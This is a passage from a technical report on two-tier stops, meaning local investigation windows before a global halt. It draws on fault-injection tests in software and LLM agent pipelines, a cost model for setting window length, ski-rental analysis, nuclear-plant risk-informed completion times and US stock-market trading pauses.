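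Paul and Nandy then built a system of six components and introduced 23 kinds of fault, running each 100 times with and without various protections. One protection was a circuit breaker, which stops sending requests to a component that keeps failing. It tripped after five failures in 30 seconds, and for the next 30 seconds the rest of the system received a prepared fallback response instead of waiting. Faults reached an average of 3.8 components without breakers and 0.4 with them.

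The breaker combines a local hold with a substitute for the missing output, so the other components can keep running, much as a line segment does while it uses up buffered cars. But the substitute may be worse than the real output, and the first few failures get through before the breaker trips. As Paul and Nandy describe it, the breaker lacks the other half of a two-tier stop because it neither calls a person to investigate nor halts the whole system.

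They also tested giving each component its own share of memory, connections and permitted requests, so that one failing component could not use up what the others needed. This cut the share of requests affected by a fault from 78% to 28%. All these results come from one test system, and Paul and Nandy warn that systems with 20 or more components, or with people in the loop, may fail in other ways. The direction of the effect is believable because the mechanism is simple, but the percentages will probably differ in other systems.

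About half of the incidents in their reports were silent failures, in which the system kept producing plausible but wrong output. Neither protection solves this problem if it watches only for errors. Silent failures took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. A five-minute window after 4.2 days would add less than 0.1% to the time the fault had been running (own arithmetic), so shortening the window would achieve almost nothing. In Paul and Nandy's tests, checks on the quality of what passes between components worked better, catching 73% of silent failures before they reached users. A breaker needs such checks as well, because most of these failures produce no error message for it to count.

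### What later stages can recover

Some faults that have spread can still be corrected, provided later stages have the information to do so. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, using a pipeline of four agents that solved maths problems. The first extracted the relevant facts, the second set up the calculation, the third computed the answer and the fourth formatted it. Each agent after the first saw only the previous agent's message. The researchers inserted a wrong intermediate step and a wrong answer into the first agent's message.

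On Qwen3-14B, the main model, the pipeline solved 57% of the problems without the fault and about 21% with it, retaining 0.368 of its normal accuracy. When all three later agents could also see the original problem, it retained 0.692. Most of the benefit came from showing the problem to the agent that received the faulty message directly. Accuracy with the fault rose from about 21% to 53% when only that agent saw the problem, and to 60% when all three did (calculated here from the published ratios).

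To check that the longer prompts were not responsible, the researchers replaced words in the problem with blanks. Retention fell to 0.221 when every word was blank and rose as more words became visible. Giving the agents the earlier messages was not an adequate substitute, because it also passed on the fault.

The same applied to an agent added to inspect the work. An inspector that could see the original problem raised accuracy by 36 to 61 percentage points more than one that could not. On the two Qwen models, the inspector without the problem changed no results. A responder in a two-tier stop may likewise see that an agent's output looks odd but be unable to tell whether it is wrong. Saving the original task with each trigger would give the responder something to check the output against.

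Showing agents the original problem also helped when there was no fault. On Qwen3-14B, it raised fault-free accuracy from 57% to 87%, and the researchers could not reliably distinguish the benefit under the fault from this general improvement. On three of the four models, a single direct request beat the original four-agent pipeline. Part of the apparent recovery may therefore come from fixing a pipeline that gave agents too little information even without the fault.

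The experiment used 120 maths problems, four fairly small open models and one main type of fault. The fault did no detectable harm on Llama 3.1 8B, so only the other three models provide evidence about recovery. Bu and colleagues label many of their comparisons exploratory, and they finalised their statistical test plan after seeing the main results. A maths problem is also unusually easy to solve again from its original wording, whereas an agent that depends on a long conversation or changing data may have no such starting point. A later stage that spots the error can correct a figure, but it cannot take back an email already sent.

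## Setting the length from costs and response times

The escape time limits how long the window can safely be, but a shorter window may cost less. A designer can calculate the best length from estimates of the halt cost, the harm rate and how quickly responders work. The cost model below and its results are original to this report, and the costs in its examples are invented.

### When another minute is worth waiting

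Let H be the halt cost and d(t) the average harm rate, t minutes into the window, across the cases still open. Let h(t) be the rate at which the responder resolves those open cases. If h(t) is 0.1 per minute, the responder resolves roughly a tenth of them in the next minute. Waiting a short extra time Δ therefore costs d(t)·Δ in harm and has a probability of h(t)·Δ of saving the halt cost. It is worth waiting while

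H·h(t) > d(t)

The total cost leads to the same condition. If S(t) is the share of cases still open at time t, a window of length T costs on average

∫₀ᵀ d(t)·S(t) dt + H·S(T)

The slope of this cost is S(T)·[d(T) − H·h(T)], so lengthening the window lowers the cost as long as H·h(T) is larger than d(T).

If the resolution rate and the harm rate are both constant, the best window is either zero or unlimited. Suppose a halt costs 100 and the responder always resolves a tenth of open cases per minute, so each minute of waiting saves 10 on average. If the harm rate is 5 per minute, waiting is as worthwhile in the hundredth minute as in the first. If it is 20, waiting is never worthwhile. A window of limited length can have the lowest average cost only if the resolution rate falls over time or the harm rate rises.

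Resolution rates often fall because responders deal with the easy cases first and the hard ones remain. *Optimizing Waiting Thresholds Within A State Machine* (Pandey, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reports this pattern in Microsoft's Azure cloud. When a server stops responding, the control software waits for it to recover by itself and reboots it if it does not. The longer a server had been unresponsive, the less likely it was to recover soon.

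Pandey and colleagues measured both harm and halt cost in downtime. Their harm rate is therefore one minute of downtime per minute of waiting, and their halt cost is the time a reboot takes. They reboot when the recovery rate falls to 1 divided by the reboot time, which is the condition above in different units. Azure had been waiting 10 minutes everywhere for historical reasons, and Pandey and colleagues estimated that switching to the calculated limit would cut total downtime by 10%.

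### A worked example with false alarms and real faults

Suppose a share p of triggers are false alarms, which do no harm and which the responder clears at a constant rate m. The rest are real faults, which do harm at rate d until the process halts. A window of length T then costs on average

(1 − p)·d·T + H·[p·exp(−mT) + 1 − p]

The first term is the harm that real faults do while the window is open. The second is the halt cost multiplied by the conversion rate, which consists of the false alarms not yet cleared plus all the real faults. Setting the slope to zero gives the best length:

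T = (1/m)·ln[ p·m·H / ((1 − p)·d) ]

If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best window is zero.

Suppose nine in ten triggers are false alarms (p = 0.9), the responder clears false alarms at a rate of 1 per minute, a halt costs 100, and a real fault does harm at 5 per minute. The expression inside the logarithm is then 180, so the best window is about 5.2 minutes.

At that length, the average cost per trigger is about 13.1. Halting for real faults accounts for 10 of this, harm during the window for 2.6 and halting for uncleared false alarms for 0.5. Under a binary rule, halting immediately at every trigger would cost 100 per trigger. Letting the process run for eight hours, with no halt at the end, would cost 240 on average, because one trigger in ten is a real fault that does 2,400 of harm.

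Each responder in this example works at a steady pace, but the resolution rate across all open cases falls. This happens because real faults make up a growing share of the open cases as responders clear the false alarms.

| Minutes elapsed | Triggers still open | Real faults among them | Expected saving per further minute, H·h(t) | Expected harm per further minute, d(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 90 | 0.5 |
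| 1 | 43% | 23% | 77 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 22% | 45% | 55 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 14% | 69% | 31 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 12% | 86% | 14 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 11% | 94% | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 10% | 98% | 2.2 | 4.9 |

The last two columns cross between the fifth and sixth minutes. By then, a case that is still open is very probably a real fault, even if the responder has found no direct evidence of one.

### The minimum useful window

Responders rarely start work as soon as a trigger arrives. If this responder needs 2 minutes to reach the fault, the best window grows by 2 minutes, to 7.2, and the average cost rises by 1, to 14.1.

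A window of 2 minutes or less is now worse than none, because it delays the halt without giving anyone time to clear a false alarm. The minimum useful window is the shortest one with a lower average cost than an immediate halt. At a harm rate of 5, it is just over 2 minutes, because even a few seconds of work save more than the delay has cost. This minimum rises with the harm rate until no window is useful.

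| Harm rate per minute | Minimum useful window | Window from the formula, plus 2 minutes | Average cost of that window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 min | 7.2 min | 14 |
| 50 | 2.1 min | 4.9 min | 39 |
| 150 | 2.6 min | 3.8 min | 82 |
| 300 | None | 3.1 min | 133 |

In the last row, the formula produces a window that costs 133, compared with 100 for an immediate halt. The formula finds the best time to stop once the responder has started, but the 2 minutes before that have already cost 60. A designer therefore has to compare the window's total cost with H before using it. With the 2-minute delay, a window is worthwhile up to a harm rate of about 200 per minute. With no delay, it would be worthwhile up to 900, so moving responders closer to the process can matter more than changing the window's length.

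The minute-by-minute condition also fails because of the delay. *Stability and Optimization of Speculative Queueing Networks* (2021) applies a similar test to timeouts in computer systems, in which the system stops if stopping now is better than continuing for one more step and then stopping. The test gives the best answer for many stopping problems. Here it would halt the process at once, because nobody can resolve anything in the first minute, and would miss the savings that begin in the third. Pandey and colleagues found the same problem with groups of servers that mostly recover after five to ten minutes. The cost for such groups can rise before it falls, so the first point where the two rates are equal may be the worst time to stop.

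### Responders who clear a real fault

The calculations so far assume that the responder never mistakes a real fault for a false alarm. Suppose instead that they do so for 5% of real faults, and each mistake causes a loss of 20,000. The average loss per trigger is 0.1 × 0.05 × 20,000 = 100, which raises the cost of the 7.2-minute window from 14 to 114. An immediate halt is then cheaper again, even though the harm rate is only 5. With a loss of 20,000 per mistake, the window is worthwhile only if the responder wrongly clears fewer than about 4.3% of real faults.

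That comparison assumes that the people who investigate after a halt would catch every fault the responder misses. If they would also miss half of those faults, the window adds only 50 to the losses and costs about 64, so it is better than the immediate halt. The choice depends on how much worse a hurried check of a running process is than an unhurried check of a stopped one.

A slower, more careful check can lower the average cost. Suppose the responder must collect evidence before a reset, which halves the clearing rate to 0.5 per minute but reduces wrong clearances from 5% to 1%. The best window lengthens from 7.2 to 11 minutes, and the average cost falls from 114 to about 37. Shortening the window to pressure the responder could easily raise the average cost.

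### Capping the window at the escape time

The model represents a known escape time as a sudden jump in the harm rate. Harm after the escape exceeds anything the responder could save, so the window must close early enough for the halt to take effect before the fault escapes. The designer uses the shorter of the formula's length and the longest length the escape time allows. The escape-time limit should hold even when cost estimates change, because those estimates don't affect how fast the fault spreads.

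In the earlier example of a fault that escapes after 10 minutes, noticing and halting took 3 minutes, so the window had to be shorter than 7. The formula gave 7.2 minutes, and shortening that to just under 7 barely raises the average cost. If the fault escaped after 6 minutes, the window would have to be under 3, which would leave the responder a minute or less to work after the 2-minute delay. The average cost would then be at least 45, over three times that of the 7-minute window, though still well below the 100 for an immediate halt. If the fault escaped after 5 minutes, the responder would arrive as the window closed. The designer would then have to halt immediately, bring the responder closer or use a local hold to lengthen the escape time.

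When the escape time is uncertain, the designer can add the risk of escape to the harm rate, d. If a real fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping each minute and an escape costs 20,000, the risk adds 20 per minute. In the example, this raises d from 5 to 25 and shortens the best window from 7.2 to about 5.6 minutes.

### When response times are unknown

A new process has no record of how quickly its responders clear faults, so the designer can't estimate m. The choice then resembles the ski-rental problem in computer science, in which a skier who doesn't know how many days they will ski must decide each morning whether to rent again or buy. Renting corresponds to leaving the window open, and buying corresponds to the global halt.

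The standard answer is to keep renting until the rent paid equals the purchase price. For a two-tier stop, this means halting at

T = H/d

If every open case does harm at rate d until someone resolves it, this rule never costs more than twice what a person with perfect hindsight would pay. The proof takes two lines, where τ is the time the responder would need:

- If τ ≤ H/d, the rule costs d·τ, and so does the best choice in hindsight, which is also to wait.
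- If τ > H/d, the rule costs d·(H/d) + H = 2H, and the best choice in hindsight is to halt at once for H.

No other fixed window has a better guarantee. In the worst case, the responder would have succeeded just after the window closed, and the total cost is d·T + H. The better choice in hindsight would have cost the smaller of d·T and H, so the total is always at least twice that amount.

The rule comes from research on computer memory. *Competitive snoopy caching* (Karlin, Manasse, Rudolph and colleagues, 1988; preliminary version 1986) studied processors that each keep local copies of shared data. A processor must either keep updating a copy, which takes a little work each time, or discard it and risk a lot of work to fetch it again. In a follow-up, *Competitive Randomized Algorithms for Non-Uniform Problems*, Karlin, Manasse and colleagues applied the idea to a program waiting for a resource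 that another program is using. The program can keep checking, or give up its turn on the processor and spend a fixed amount of time restarting. They proved that a program that keeps checking for as long as a restart takes, then gives up its turn, never uses more than twice as much processor time as the best choice, and that no fixed rule can guarantee a lower ratio.

Some of the harm may also continue after a halt. *Controlling tail risk in two-slope ski rental* (2025) covers a version of the problem where a lower cost continues after the purchase. The factor of two still holds if d counts only the harm a halt would prevent, because the remaining harm adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison.

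The guarantee does not cover false alarms that do no harm. With perfect hindsight, nobody would halt for one, so the cost would be zero. Under the rule, a false alarm that outlasts the window costs a full halt, which is more than any multiple of zero. The worked example above contains many such alarms, so the guarantee does not apply to the 20-minute window calculated there from H/d.

The rule fits better when a local hold stops the affected cell, because the hold then costs the same in lost output, say 5 per minute, whether or not the fault is real. With the other figures from the worked example unchanged and no delay before the responder starts, a designer who knows all the figures would choose a window of 5.1 minutes, at an average cost of 17.6. A designer who knows only H and d would follow the rule and choose 20 minutes, at an average cost of 24.5. With perfect hindsight the average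 cost would be 14.5, so the rule costs 1.7 times as much, which is within its guarantee.

Karlin and colleagues also showed that choosing the waiting time at random lowers the guaranteed ratio from 2 to e/(e − 1), about 1.58. The random times lie between zero and H/d, with longer ones more likely. The guarantee applies to the cost averaged over the random choice, and only if the time a case needs does not depend on that choice. For a human team, the gain is probably not worth having a deadline that changes with every trigger.

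They also proposed a simpler rule that learns from experience. If the last wait would have ended within H/d, the program waits up to H/d next time. Otherwise, it gives up at once. Over a long run, the rule's cost is at most three times that of the best choice. In their setting, a program can find out how long the resource stayed busy even after the program has stopped waiting. The rule is harder to apply to a two-tier stop because a team that has halted a whole process often cannot tell how much longer the responder would have needed.

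### Using rough estimates of response times

Many designers have some idea of how long cases last, even if the record is short. An average is a poor summary when most cases are either quick or very slow. Kim and Fan (2026), in *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice*, give an example in which a skier skis for one day with probability 0.8 and for five days with probability 0.2. Renting costs 1 per day and buying costs 3. Planning for the average of 1.8 days would mean never buying, at an expected cost of 1.8. Renting for one day and buying on the second has an expected cost of only 1.6, because anyone still skiing on the second day will ski for all five.

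Cui and Dinitz (2026), in *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality*, also start from a prediction of the whole range of durations. They calculate the best time to buy if the prediction is right, then wait a little longer in case it is slightly wrong. A two-tier stop needs such a margin when response times cluster. If every false alarm in the worked example took exactly 4 minutes to clear, a 4-minute window would cost 12. If responders slowed to 4.5 minutes, every false alarm would end in a halt and the cost would rise to 102. A 5-minute window would cost 12.5 in both cases.

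Kim and Fan protect against larger errors by keeping the calculated time within a range around the break-even point. In the example with the local hold, the break-even point is 20 minutes. A range from half to twice that, or 10 to 40 minutes, guarantees a cost at most three times that of the best choice in hindsight. The calculated 5.1 minutes would become 10, and the average cost would rise from 17.6 to 19.5 if the estimates were right. A wider range follows the estimates more closely but has a weaker guarantee. The escape time remains the upper limit on the window, even if it is shorter than the range's minimum.

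The best length also depends on what the designer wants to minimise. In *Average-Case Competitive Analyses for Ski-Rental Problems*, Fujiwara and Iwama minimised the average ratio of the cost paid to the lowest cost possible in hindsight. With a constant resolution rate, a break-even point of 20 minutes and an average response time of 40 minutes, their result gives a window of 8 to 10 minutes. Minimising the average cost would instead mean halting at once. The ratio gives great weight to cases that are resolved quickly, because their cost in hindsight is very small. A company paying for harm and halts will usually care more about the total cost.

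### Which estimates matter most

Most of the inputs to the formula affect the length only through a logarithm. In the worked example, doubling the halt cost or halving the harm rate lengthens the window by about 42 seconds. The clearing rate m also appears outside the logarithm, so responders who work half as fast need a window of 9 minutes instead of 5.2.

The last column below gives the cost of keeping the original 5.2-minute window when one of the inputs is wrong. The responder starts at once in every row.

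| What is different | Best window | Average cost at best window | Average cost at 5.2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.2 min | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Halt cost is 1,000, not 100 | 7.5 min | 104.2 | 107.6 |
| Harm rate is 50, not 5 | 2.9 min | 29.5 | 36.5 |
| False alarms are 50% of triggers, not 90% | 3.0 min | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| Clearing rate is 0.5 per minute, not 1 | 9.0 min | 15.5 | 19.3 |
| Clearing rate is 0.1 per minute, not 1 | 28.9 min | 29.5 | 66.1 |

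A tenfold error in the harm rate adds 7 to the average cost, and a tenfold error in the clearing rate adds nearly 37. Smaller errors add little, because the cost changes slowly near its minimum. With the original inputs, any window between 4 and 8 minutes has an average cost within 1 of the minimum. Pandey and colleagues found a similarly flat curve for their servers and suggested using that leeway to avoid leaving any single server down for too long.

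The assumed distribution of response times matters little in this example too. Suppose the average clearing time stayed at 1 minute but a few false alarms took much longer to clear, following a Lomax distribution with shape parameter 2, one of the types Pandey and colleagues considered. The best window would then be 6.1 minutes, and keeping the window at 5.2 minutes would add only 0.1 to the cost.

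The clearing rate is one of the easier inputs to measure because every trigger provides an observation. The record of past windows still needs careful interpretation, since a halt cuts the slowest cases short. Companies can usually estimate the cost of a halt from lost output and the work of restarting. The share of false alarms is harder to estimate because someone has to check later whether the cleared cases were harmless.

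The harm rate, the chance of wrongly clearing a real fault and the resulting loss are the hardest inputs to estimate. All three must be estimated from real faults, which may be rare, and a wrong clearance can go unnoticed until the damage appears. An error in the harm rate changes the length of the window only slightly. But the expected loss from wrong clearances is added directly to the total cost, so an error in that estimate can reverse the decision to have a window. In the example with the 2-minute delay, the immediate halt becomes cheaper once the expected loss passes about 86 per trigger. If each wrong clearance causes a loss of 20,000, the expected loss per trigger is 80 when the responder wrongly clears 4% of real faults and 100 when they wrongly clear 5%. A company would need thousands of real faults to tell those two rates apart reliably. Where a single mistake could be catastrophic,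 designers may do better to set the window from a fixed allowance of risk, as nuclear plants do.

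## Setting the length from a risk budget, as nuclear plants do

When a safety component fails at a US nuclear reactor, the company running the plant must restore it within a fixed "completion time" or shut the reactor down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets companies extend this time if they can calculate how much the failure adds to the risk of a serious accident. The extended time ends when the added risk reaches a fixed budget or after 30 days, whichever comes first.

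### The fixed completion time

Each plant's licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must be working. Important safety systems usually have two or more "trains", separate sets of equipment that can each do the job alone. The NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a template for approving extensions, gives an example in which one subsystem has failed and the company has 7 days to restore it. If it misses that deadline, it must stop the chain reaction within 6 hours of the deadline and reach cold shutdown within 36 hours of it. It may call off the shutdown if the repair succeeds first.

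Here the completion time is the local investigation window, and the shutdown is the global halt. The reactor runs normally during the window, because a broken safety component does harm only if an accident happens while it is out of service. The escape time is therefore random, and the harm rate is the probability of an accident per year.

Federal regulation requires the company to shut down or follow a permitted remedy, but sets no deadlines. *Risk-Managed Technical Specifications (RMTS) Guidelines* (2006), a draft from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, says the deadlines come from each plant's own specifications. According to the NRC, these deadlines are based on operating experience, insights about risk and engineering judgement.

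### Turning a risk budget into days

The extension uses two measures of risk. Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents per year that seriously damage the reactor's fuel. Large early release frequency includes only accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material before emergency measures can protect people nearby. Engineers estimate both with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines how often events such as power cuts and pipe breaks occur with the chance that the safety equipment fails to control them.

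The NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026), part of its inspection manual, gives the added probability of core damage as

increase in core damage frequency × hours out of service / 8,760

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Setting this equal to the budget gives the length of the window:

allowed time = risk budget / increase in risk per year

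The formula has the same form as the break-even rule H/d, with a fixed risk allowance in place of the halt cost. NEI sets the budget at 1 in 100,000 for core damage and 1 in 1,000,000 for a large early release. If a failure raises core damage frequency by 1.2 in 10,000 per year, the first budget lasts 30.4 days, which the backstop cuts to 30. If the same failure also raised large early release frequency by 2 in 100,000 per year, the second budget would run out first, after about 18 days, and set the limit (own arithmetic).

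An increase in core damage frequency of 1 in 1,000 per year would use up the budget in 3.65 days (own arithmetic). In practice, a plant could not use that time, because NEI also requires the company to treat the deadline as missed once total core damage frequency reaches 1 in 1,000 per year, and the increase plus the plant's ordinary risk would exceed that limit. This second limit acts as an override signal, since the budget alone would let a plant run at very high risk for a short time.

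The company must also take measures to reduce the danger once the added risk reaches a tenth of the budget, which takes about 3 days in the 30.4-day example. The NRC mentions working around the clock and installing backup equipment.

The calculation leaves out how soon the repair is likely to succeed. NEI requires the company to assume that the component stays broken, so an optimistic repair schedule cannot lengthen the window.

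### Why there is a 30-day backstop

NEI gives practical reasons for choosing 30 days. Some fixed completion times were already that long, and many plants need up to 30 days for complicated repairs and the tests that follow. NEI also considered 30 days conservative compared with a 90-day limit in another NRC rule.

The backstop is not calculated from the risk model, so it still limits the added risk when the model is wrong. Suppose the model puts the increase in core damage frequency at 5 in 100,000 per year, but the true figure is ten times higher. The formula would allow 73 days, and the added risk over that time would be 1 in 10,000, ten times the budget. The 30-day backstop would limit it to about 4 in 100,000 (own arithmetic).

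### When a second component fails

A second failure makes the plant use up its risk budget faster. In an example from NEI, a company has 30 days to restore a failed component, and a second component fails on day 5. A new calculation moves the deadline to day 27, counted from the first failure. On day 20, the company restores the second component and the deadline returns to day 30.

We can also work out from the example how much of the budget the plant has used. The first failure alone would have used a tenth of the budget by day 7, so it adds about 5 in 100,000 per year to core damage frequency. The two failures together must add about 15 in 100,000 per year for the budget to run out on day 27.

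| Day | Event | Budget used (own arithmetic) | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First component fails | 0% | Day 30 |
| 5 | Second component fails | 7% | Day 27 |
| 20 | Company restores the second component | 70% | Day 30 |

The risk from days 5 to 20 still counts after the second repair. NEI does not let the company restart the clock until it has restored every component that is past its fixed completion time, or the plant has moved to a state where the requirement no longer applies. This prevents repeated resets, which are a problem in the fire alarm sequence.

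A calculated time can also be shorter than the fixed one. If two components are out of service and their combined risk would use up the budget before either fixed time ends, the calculated time applies instead. Ordinary specifications do not require this check of combined risk.

After an unplanned failure, the company has 12 hours to recalculate, or less if the affected component has a shorter fixed time. Twelve hours at the highest risk level the guidelines allow would use about 14% of the budget, by this report's own arithmetic. If the new deadline has already passed when the company finishes recalculating, the NRC requires the shutdown clocks to start.

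One failure may also mean another is coming, because both trains could share the same defect. If the company has not finished checking for a shared defect by the end of the fixed time, the NRC requires it to include that possibility in the calculation or take extra steps to protect the remaining equipment.

The company must also stabilise the plant before it considers an extension. NEI gives the example of a plant whose batteries are discharging and whose electrical system voltage is falling. The fixed times apply until both stop, because a calculation based on the plant's present condition would soon be out of date.

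### What longer windows could add to the risk

Extensions may leave components out of service for more of the year. In an NRC study, *Assessing the Impact of TSTF 505 Initiative 4B Risk-Informed Completion Times*, Zoulis estimated how much this could raise core damage frequency. The study used nine plant models covering seven licensees (companies licensed to run reactors) that had adopted the extensions or were expected to.

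Each model included the share of the year that components normally spend in testing and maintenance. Zoulis doubled that share for every component, then multiplied it by five, and finally set it to 30 days a year, or 8.2%. The table converts the results to expected core damage accidents per million years of operation.

| Plant | Normal | Doubled | Five times | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensee 1, plant 1 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 15.1 | 91.9 |
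| Licensee 1, plant 2 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 18.0 | 108.0 |
| Licensee 2 | 7.2 | 10.8 | 28.3 | 50.8 |
| Licensee 3 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 7.9 | 35.6 |
| Licensee 4, plant 1 | 8.7 | 10.4 | 16.6 | 31.7 |
| Licensee 4, plant 2 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 29.7 | 70.0 |
| Licensee 5 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 18.0 | 62.1 |
| Licensee 6 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 16.8 |
| Licensee 7 | 10.4 | 14.7 | 28.6 | 63.8 |

Doubling the time out of service raised core damage frequency by 12% to 49%, and multiplying that time by five raised the frequency by 49% to 291%. In the 30-day case, it rose by 265% to 1,003%. The risk budget equals the risk of one year at a rate of 10 accidents per million years, so using it up once adds about as much risk as a year of normal operation at a typical plant in the table.

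For lasting changes to a plant, the NRC's guideline is an increase of no more than 10 per million years. All nine models stayed within it when the time out of service doubled. In the five-times case, three exceeded it, reaching up to about twice the guideline, and in the 30-day case all nine did. Zoulis notes that the guideline is not a hard limit, but also concludes that even the 30-day results were below the NRC's thresholds. The study's figures contradict that conclusion, both in the increases and in the total for the second plant of Licensee 1, which was 108 per million years, above the threshold of 100.

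Zoulis traced the unusually high results for Licensee 1 partly to outage combinations that the plants' rules would forbid, such as pumps from opposite trains being out for maintenance together. The software's processing rules had left these combinations in. Zoulis gave no such explanation for the large increases at Licensees 2 and 7 in the five-times case.

Several assumptions probably make the estimates too high. Companies would not keep every component out of service for 30 days a year, and most try to finish maintenance within the fixed times. The models also left out the benefit of the precautions that companies must take during an extension. On the other hand, the NRC's models contain fewer components than the plants' own, and Zoulis did not calculate large early release frequency. Zoulis estimated what could happen and did not measure how much longer components stay out of service once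 a company starts using extensions. Those measurements would show which column of the table is closest to reality.

The figures also suggest that longer outages add to one another's risk. The five-times case has four times as much extra time out of service as the doubled case, but in seven of the nine models the added risk was more than four times as large (own arithmetic). Longer outages are more likely to overlap, and a plant with two components out at once may have lost its backup.

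### When a whole safety function is lost

The formula can allow a long window even when both trains of a system have failed. Suppose an accident that needs the system happens once in 10,000 years and always damages the core if neither train works. The calculated time is 36.5 days, which the backstop would cut to 30 days (own arithmetic). The plant would have no protection against that accident for a month, and its safety would depend entirely on the estimate of how rare the accident is.

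An earlier version of the extension scheme, available to plants from 2012, allowed extensions in some of these cases. In the scheme's example, a company that unexpectedly found both subsystems inoperable had 1 hour to restore one, but could calculate a longer time if at least one train could still do its job according to the risk model. NEI's example is a valve that moves too slowly to pass its test, but whose speed doesn't affect whether it can do its job in an accident. The company can treat that valve as working in the risk model even though it is inoperable under the specifications.

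In November 2016, the NRC suspended its approval of that version because of problems it had found while reviewing plants' applications (NRC letter, *Issues with Technical Specifications Task Force Traveler TSTF-505, Revision 1*, 2016). In a draft reply, the Technical Specifications Task Force, which represents reactor owners, wrote that most of the concerns were about cases in which every train of a required system was inoperable. It offered to leave these cases out of new applications and propose them separately later, and expected the rest of the scheme to provide most of the benefit. The company operating the Vogtle plant in Georgia still planned to seek limited extensions for such cases.

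Under the 2018 revision, the NRC does not allow a calculated time when a system can no longer perform its safety function. The NRC bases this on defence in depth, the principle that a plant should never depend on a single layer of protection, however strong. The NRC approved a further revision in December 2023, according to the TSTF (2024), so the wording at some plants may now differ.

The same restriction makes sense for other two-tier stops, because a window is easier to justify when something else can still contain the fault while the responder works.

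### The risk of shutting down

A reactor is still dangerous after it is stopped because the fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends. Pumps and power supplies must therefore keep working, and operators have to take the plant through several changes of state in which equipment can fail or people can make mistakes. If the broken component helps to remove heat, the shutdown may depend on the one remaining train of equipment. NEI lists avoiding unnecessary changes of operating mode as one way flexible completion times can reduce risk.

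Suppose, using invented figures, that shutting down and restarting adds a one-in-a-million chance of core damage, and that running with the broken component adds 5 in 100,000 per year compared with staying shut down. The two risks are equal after 7.3 days, so a 3-day repair is safer with the reactor running, and a 14-day repair is safer after a prompt shutdown. If the company runs the reactor for 14 days and then has to shut down anyway, it takes on both risks.

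The official formula measures the added risk against the same plant running with all its equipment available, not against the risk of shutting down, so the budget is the same whether the shutdown would be easy or hazardous. A designer whose process is dangerous to stop should estimate that danger separately, because a budget that ignores it could force a halt that is riskier than running for a few more days during the repair.

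### What the method needs

A risk budget is useful only if the risk model is good. Zoulis notes that outside experts must review a plant's model and that the company must resolve their findings or show that they don't affect the result. NEI requires that the model match the plant as it actually operates and that companies update it at least every two refuelling cycles. The calculated times must also account for fires, floods and other external events, if necessary through cautious estimates made outside the model. Before using the method, a company must test whether other reasonable assumptions would change the calculated times much. If it cannot adequately assess the risk of a failure, the fixed completion time still applies.

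NRC inspectors can also check the calculations afterwards. Under the NRC's inspection manual, they judge how serious a mistake was by the difference between the plant's actual risk and the risk the company calculated.

Finally, the total risk a plant takes over many extensions needs a limit. A company that used its full budget twice in a year would add 2 in 100,000 to that year's risk of core damage, twice the NRC's guideline for lasting changes, without exceeding the limit on either extension. NEI therefore requires companies to track the risk from all their extensions and compare the total with the guideline. One method it suggests is a 52-week average, updated weekly.

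This limit is weaker than the others because a company that exceeds it has to correct its practices but can keep the reactor running. A designer who wanted a firmer rule could set a yearly budget and refuse further extensions once the process had used it up. Responders would still have the fixed completion time for each new fault, so using up the budget would not by itself halt the process.

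## Two-tier stops against immediate halts, with evidence from stock markets

US stock exchanges have tried both an immediate halt and a two-tier stop on trading in individual shares. From 2010, they paused trading in a share as soon as its price had moved too far. In 2013 and 2014, they replaced that rule with Limit Up-Limit Down, which pauses trading only if the market doesn't correct itself within 15 seconds. The exchanges and their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), have published detailed figures on both.

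The exchanges introduced both rules in response to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. In 20 minutes that afternoon, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level, according to *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* by SEC economists Moise and Flaherty (2017). Prices soon recovered, and the exchanges cancelled those trades.

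### From an immediate pause to a 15-second window

The first rule, the single-stock circuit breaker, paused trading in a share for at least five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Completed trades triggered the pause, so at least one trade at a bad price had to happen first. A single mistaken trade could also halt trading in a share that had nothing wrong with it.

Limit Up-Limit Down instead sets a price band around each share and blocks trades outside it. The middle of the band is a reference price, the average price of trades in the previous five minutes. For most shares above $3, the band extends 5% either way in Tier 1 (large companies and heavily traded funds) and 10% in Tier 2 (the rest). In an example from the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), a Tier 1 share with a reference price of $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25.

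Suppose a burst of selling uses up the buy orders near $25, and the cheapest offer falls to $23.75. The share enters a "limit state", in which people can still trade at $23.75 but no lower. Anyone who thinks the share is worth more has 15 seconds to buy. If traders buy or cancel every offer at that price in time, normal trading resumes. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause on every exchange.

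The listing exchange ends the pause with an auction. The pause can last longer than five minutes if the exchange cannot find a suitable price. Other exchanges could once resume trading after 10 minutes without the auction, but an amendment described in the Federal Register (2017) makes them wait for it, however long it takes. According to the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019), the exchanges wanted to concentrate orders in that auction and avoid repeated pauses like those of 24 August 2015. If a pause is still running in the last 10 minutes of the trading day, the share goes straight to the closing auction (LULD Plan website).

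The trigger is an offer or bid that reaches the band, and if the window expires without a resolution, trading in that share pauses. This is a global halt for the share, but the rest of the market keeps trading. Unlike a factory or a fire alarm system, the market has no designated responder and no acknowledgement step. Whoever chooses to trade resolves the problem, usually without knowing what caused it.

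### How often the window prevents a pause

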